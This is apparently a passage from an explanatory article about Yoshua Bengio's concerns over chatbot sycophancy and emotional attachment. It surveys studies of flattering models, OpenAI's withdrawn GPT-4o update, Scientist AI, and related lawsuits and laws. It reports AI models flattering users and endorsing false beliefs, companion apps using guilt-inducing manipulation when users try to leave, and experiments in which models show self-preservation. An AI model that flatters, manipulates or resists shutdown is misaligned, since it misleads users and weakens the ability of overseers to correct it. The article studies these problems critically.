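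None of these experiments is quite the same as asking for faults in a research proposal, but together they suggest that the wording of Bengio's request probably mattered more than the invented colleague. A user who doesn't want to lie could start by asking a specific question about their own work.

### More accurate, or just harsher?

If Bengio's explanation of his trick is right, the chatbot now pleases him by finding faults, so it may report them whether or not they exist. Suppose he submits ten proposals, five sound and five fatally flawed. A chatbot that praises all ten and one that condemns all ten would each be right about five, though the second would seem much more honest to anyone tired of compliments. To show that the trick makes answers more accurate, someone would have to test it on good work as well as bad.

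There are signs that models can overcorrect. In the experiments by Bhalla and Gligorić, Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users, and the longer prompt made it do so more. With that prompt, it said yes to confident users less than half as often when they leaned towards yes as when they leaned towards no, so its answers still depended on what the user thought.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a similar risk in chatbots that keep notes from earlier conversations. The researchers gave five Claude models messages from users who wanted kindness after a painful event, or who were angry that soft feedback had missed their mistakes. The saved notes could tilt later feedback towards flattery for the first group and excessive criticism for the second. Memory might also make Bengio's method less effective if the chatbot has notes on the project that he now says is a colleague's.

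Even sound criticism may not improve the work. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers gave people feedback on their writing, then measured what they thought of the feedback, how they revised and how good the final text was. A similar experiment with research proposals could show whether Bengio's trick leads to better plans or only to less pleasant comments.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

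OpenAI ran into Bengio's problem on a much larger scale when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was too flattering. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quoted on his weblog, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that users' feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

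OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval, and the model's flattery increased. This is about as close as a real product has come to testing Bengio's explanation. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and thought each change might have contributed, so the effect of approval can't be isolated.

OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, included changes to reduce sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues found it much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in their experiments. But Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that it remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the test behind the Reddit figure.

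In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, fishing for agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?") tended to make older models agree more. It made many newer ones agree less, by 32 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

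Parikh points out that if developers trained models against leading questions like these, a test with the same wording will make the problem look solved. The models' answers do give Bengio a reason not to mention that he has already made up his mind, but they were yes-or-no answers about taste and personal choice, so they don't show how the same models would review a proposal.

### Do researchers agree on what sycophancy is?

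Sycophancy tests can give different results for the same model because they measure different things. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one test, which challenges a model's factual answers, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI. The experts broadly accepted that unwarranted praise counts as sycophancy, but were divided over softened feedback and reluctance to criticise.

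Bengio's complaint covers both sides of that division, since chatbots gave him too much praise and too little criticism. This kind of sycophancy has also been studied less. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that give in to a user's factual errors and only 12 with open praise of users or their work.

Some researchers think that the tests wrongly count good manners as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examined replies by human writers that had been reworded to show that the writer had listened. A standard set of measures flagged nearly all of them as validating or more positive. A good supervisor might likewise begin with what is promising in a student's plan before explaining why it won't work. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026), Ben Natan and Tsur object that earlier tests used manipulative or biased prompts, and propose a bet in which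 siding with the user comes at somebody else's expense.

These objections make it hard to measure sycophancy with a single number. They weaken Bengio's comparison less, because politeness doesn't explain why a chatbot would judge the merits of the same proposal differently when told that someone else wrote it.

### Scientist AI as the remedy

Bengio would rather remove the incentive to please than work around it. He explained how in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recorded on 16 April 2026. Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of learning to imitate people and win their approval.

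If asked about the drug trial, such a system would give a probability for a claim such as "this trial can distinguish the drug's effect from natural recovery". Its training would reward accurate estimates, whether or not they encouraged the trial's author or satisfied a reviewer. The author's name should then affect the answer only if it is evidence about the plan. Bengio compares the system to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains.

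He would first use the system as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. He hopes to later turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He says the system could reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's chatbots.

In April he had mainly mathematics to offer. He said he had worked out conditions under which the system would be extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord, and that he was about to publish a paper on the version without goals. A convincing demonstration would take another year or two of engineering and more computing power. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a model to match the leading companies' would cost billions.

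Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold up as well in practice, and fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Wiblin was also sceptical of Bengio's suggestion that it might be more capable than ordinary models, since companies would then have reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had.

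Research ideas would be hard to judge even for a system that worked as Bengio intends. Somebody may have to work on an unusual idea for three years before it becomes clear whether it was worth the time, unlike a factual question such as whether a trial has a comparison group.

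## What does Bengio fear from emotional attachment to chatbots?

On a December 2025 podcast, Bengio said that emotional attachment to chatbots seriously harms some users. He mentioned psychosis, suicide and people he knew who had quit their jobs to spend time with an AI. He said that companies have a commercial reason to encourage attachment, because flattery increases engagement more than social media could. He also feared that people attached to an AI might refuse to switch it off if it became dangerous.

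Researchers can already measure harm to users and the effect of flattery on them. The idea that people would refuse to switch off a dangerous AI is a prediction, and the evidence for it is much more indirect.

### How many people are attached?

In February 2026, Bengio said that the use of AI companions, and the attachment they generate, had "spread like wildfire" over the previous year, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026). Spotmedia's *AI chatbots are not our friends* quotes him as saying that "even ordinary chatbots can become companions," so his point extends beyond apps built for friendship or romance, such as Replika and Character.AI.

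Surveys support him on this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots, and 4% of the whole sample did so daily. In the United States, Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models.

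Most of these people are probably not attached in any worrying sense. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and that 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio led, puts the 0.07% at about 490,000 people. That implies 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be slightly more than a million. Outside researchers have little access to the conversations behind OpenAI's percentages.

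### What individual cases can prove

News reports and lawsuits about suicides among chatbot users can't show how often a chatbot contributes to one. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, even if chatbots had no effect on mental health, about 63,000 of 700 million recent ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, and some would leave painful conversations for their families to find.

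They can still show that a product failed. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, the transcript is good evidence of a dangerous fault, even if nobody can know whether that person would otherwise have lived.

With psychosis, it is also hard to tell cause from effect, since becoming ill may itself lead a person to talk to a chatbot for hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead to heavier use, and others suggesting that chatbots may amplify delusions in vulnerable people. Both could be true. The report finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, a more cautious position than Bengio's podcast remarks might suggest. His stories of acquaintances who quit their jobs are even weaker evidence, because a famous critic of AI probably hears more such stories than most people do.

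### What the trials found

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Researchers can't ethically try to make anybody psychotic, so they have measured milder outcomes such as loneliness and dependence.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak, and to discuss a particular kind of topic. Those who used it longest each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on each measure. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness could have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot,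 so it cannot show whether people would have done better without one.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a group. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. This is reassuring about the typical user over three weeks, but a trial this small would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, for better or worse.

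Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing what Bengio fears, because they varied how strongly a chatbot's behaviour invited friendship. In Llama-3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model, they identified a pattern of internal numbers, *v*, that corresponds to behaviour such as simulating emotion, sharing confidences and claiming to have lived through things. They then replaced the model's internal numbers during a conversation, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*. Setting λ to 1 gave the friendliest version, −1 gave a cold and formal one, and 0 left the model unchanged. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

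On scales from 0 to 100, the friendly versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than the cold ones did, and made them feel about 10 points more understood. Over the month, the sadness grew, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, while the feeling of being understood declined. The friendly versions' lead in how engaging people found them also shrank, from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

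This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, but the effects were modest. A 6-point increase in sadness is much less serious than quitting a job.

Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred with each day's use but did not build up over a week. But in another study, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did. De Freitas also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Such reports deserve the same caution as the reports of deaths, because nobody knows what those users would have done without the app.

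Bengio is also wary of AI as a source of emotional support. His caution seems better founded for general chatbots than for ones designed for mental health care. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the specialized ones can produce small to moderate improvements in managing depression. The report describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused the most dangerous requests but differed on ambiguous ones, such as the easiest way to buy a gun.

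### Does flattery pay?

Bengio's commercial argument is that flattery makes people use a chatbot more and that companies profit from the extra use. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested part of the first claim in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The paper is the full version of the 2025 research in which 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

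In the most realistic of the study's three experiments with people, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot took the user's side and the other disapproved. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many participants described the flattering chatbots as objective, fair or honest, which suggests that people may not recognise flattery when a chatbot agrees with them.

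The 13% is based on what people said they would do. Cheng and colleagues did not track whether anyone came back. They also did not compare flattery with neutral replies, because participants often took these as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that criticised them.

There is more direct evidence that emotional pressure keeps people talking. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used manipulative messages when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a sample of the general population, these tactics significantly increased engagement. De Freitas thinks they work because leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need care. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described similar experiences. One woman's companion constantly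 asked her to reassure it of her love, and some companions claimed that family or friends would not understand the user. This is manipulation rather than sycophancy, because making users feel guilty for leaving is not telling them what they want to hear.

None of these studies compared chatbots with social media, so Bengio's claim that chatbots can be more engaging remains untested. Some results don't fit it well. The friendly chatbots in the British trial lost much of their appeal within a month, and the most popular were only moderately friendly. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day averaged 5.3 minutes. But most participants in that trial had never used a companion app, and people who seek one out may behave very differently.

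The profit motive also varies between companies. Companion apps typically make money from engagement, according to De Freitas. A company that sells monthly subscriptions pays for the computing behind each message, so it gains more from keeping a subscriber than from lengthening their conversations. Flattery can also embarrass a company, as it did OpenAI, which withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

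Even a company that only wants its chatbot to seem kind may make it less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and tested the models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

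The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap rose to 11.9 points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Training itself does not seem to be the cause, because three of the models performed about as well as before, or better, when Ibrahim and colleagues trained them on cold versions of the same replies. The researchers tested models rather than users, so they did not measure attachment. But their results suggest that a chatbot designed to comfort people may be least reliable with unhappy users, who have the most reason to turn to it.

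In May 2026, Imagining the Digital Future surveyed 1,000 Americans who use companion chatbots. More than a third said their chatbot agreed with them too much, although many also reported getting comfort, confidence and good advice from it.

### Would attached people refuse to switch off an AI?

People have already grieved over changes to a chatbot. De Freitas and others studied Reddit posts from before and after two such changes, when Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play and when OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 in August 2025. Both changes led to more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, especially among users who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure. Many longed for the old version. The reaction to Replika's change was stronger. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though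 less than a pet.

Many ChatGPT users demanded the return of GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

The first of these reversals supports Bengio, since users objected to losing a model and persuaded a company to bring it back. But they were complaining as customers, and OpenAI had not told them that GPT-4o was too dangerous to run, so their protests don't show that they would have defended it if the company had. Reddit posts also come from people who care enough to write, so they can't show how common the feeling was. OpenAI did eventually switch the model off.

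People who trust a flattering chatbot might not believe a company or government that warned it was dangerous, particularly if the chatbot's replies contradicted the warning. Even a few of these people might cause trouble if they could copy or restart the system.

Bengio thinks that believing AI is conscious would make this problem worse. He and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino made the case in their 2025 *Science* essay, *Illusions of AI Consciousness*. According to *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a post on the Substack newsletter *Meditations on Digital Minds*, they argue that the belief could interfere with making capable AI systems safe and could call for institutional changes that society has no framework for. They recommend building systems that are more like tools and less like conscious agents, at least for now.

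In December 2025, Bengio told the Guardian that giving AI legal rights would be a huge mistake. He said that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that rights could eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. He compared the idea to offering citizenship to hostile aliens.

This argument assumes that an AI's rights would include a right to keep running, but they need not. Many countries protect dogs from cruelty and still allow officials to put down a dangerous one. Bengio could reply that people campaigning for a companion they love would hardly settle for protection from cruelty. A harder objection is that an AI might be conscious, and shutting it down could then wrong it. Building tools instead would avoid this dilemma but leave it unresolved.

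Developers have been moving in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior toward users on a ten-point scale, and the average rose by almost one point a year. In their trial, participants saw the friendly chatbots as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and a month of exposure shifted their beliefs about AI consciousness in general. But they rated the friendly versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so Bengio's more tool-like chatbots might lose little usefulness.

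### Insurance, lawsuits and rules

Bengio argued on the podcast that governments should put pressure on AI companies by requiring them to carry liability insurance. Insurers have good reason to judge the danger honestly, because they lose money on claims if they underestimate the risk and lose customers to cheaper rivals if they overestimate it.

For example, if a companion app had a million users and ten of them suffered serious harm each year, at a cost of $5 million per case, expected claims would be $50 million a year, or $50 per user. A safer design that halved the number of cases could save the company up to $25 per user in premiums, which might be worth more than the lost engagement.

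These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. An insurer only has to pay if the company is liable, which may depend on whether a court accepts that the chatbot caused the harm. Insurers would therefore face the same uncertainty about cause that researchers do. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay. Bengio also hopes for public pressure, because governments are more likely to act when voters are worried.

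American courts may soon clarify who is liable. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

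The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), on the website of Virginia's legislative services, finds documented emotional harms among adults and minors. But it describes these harms as correlated with chatbots and notes that scientific evidence on minors is limited.

At least two states have regulated companion chatbots without waiting for the verdicts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and also allows people harmed by a violation to sue. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Neither law directly bans the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas describes.
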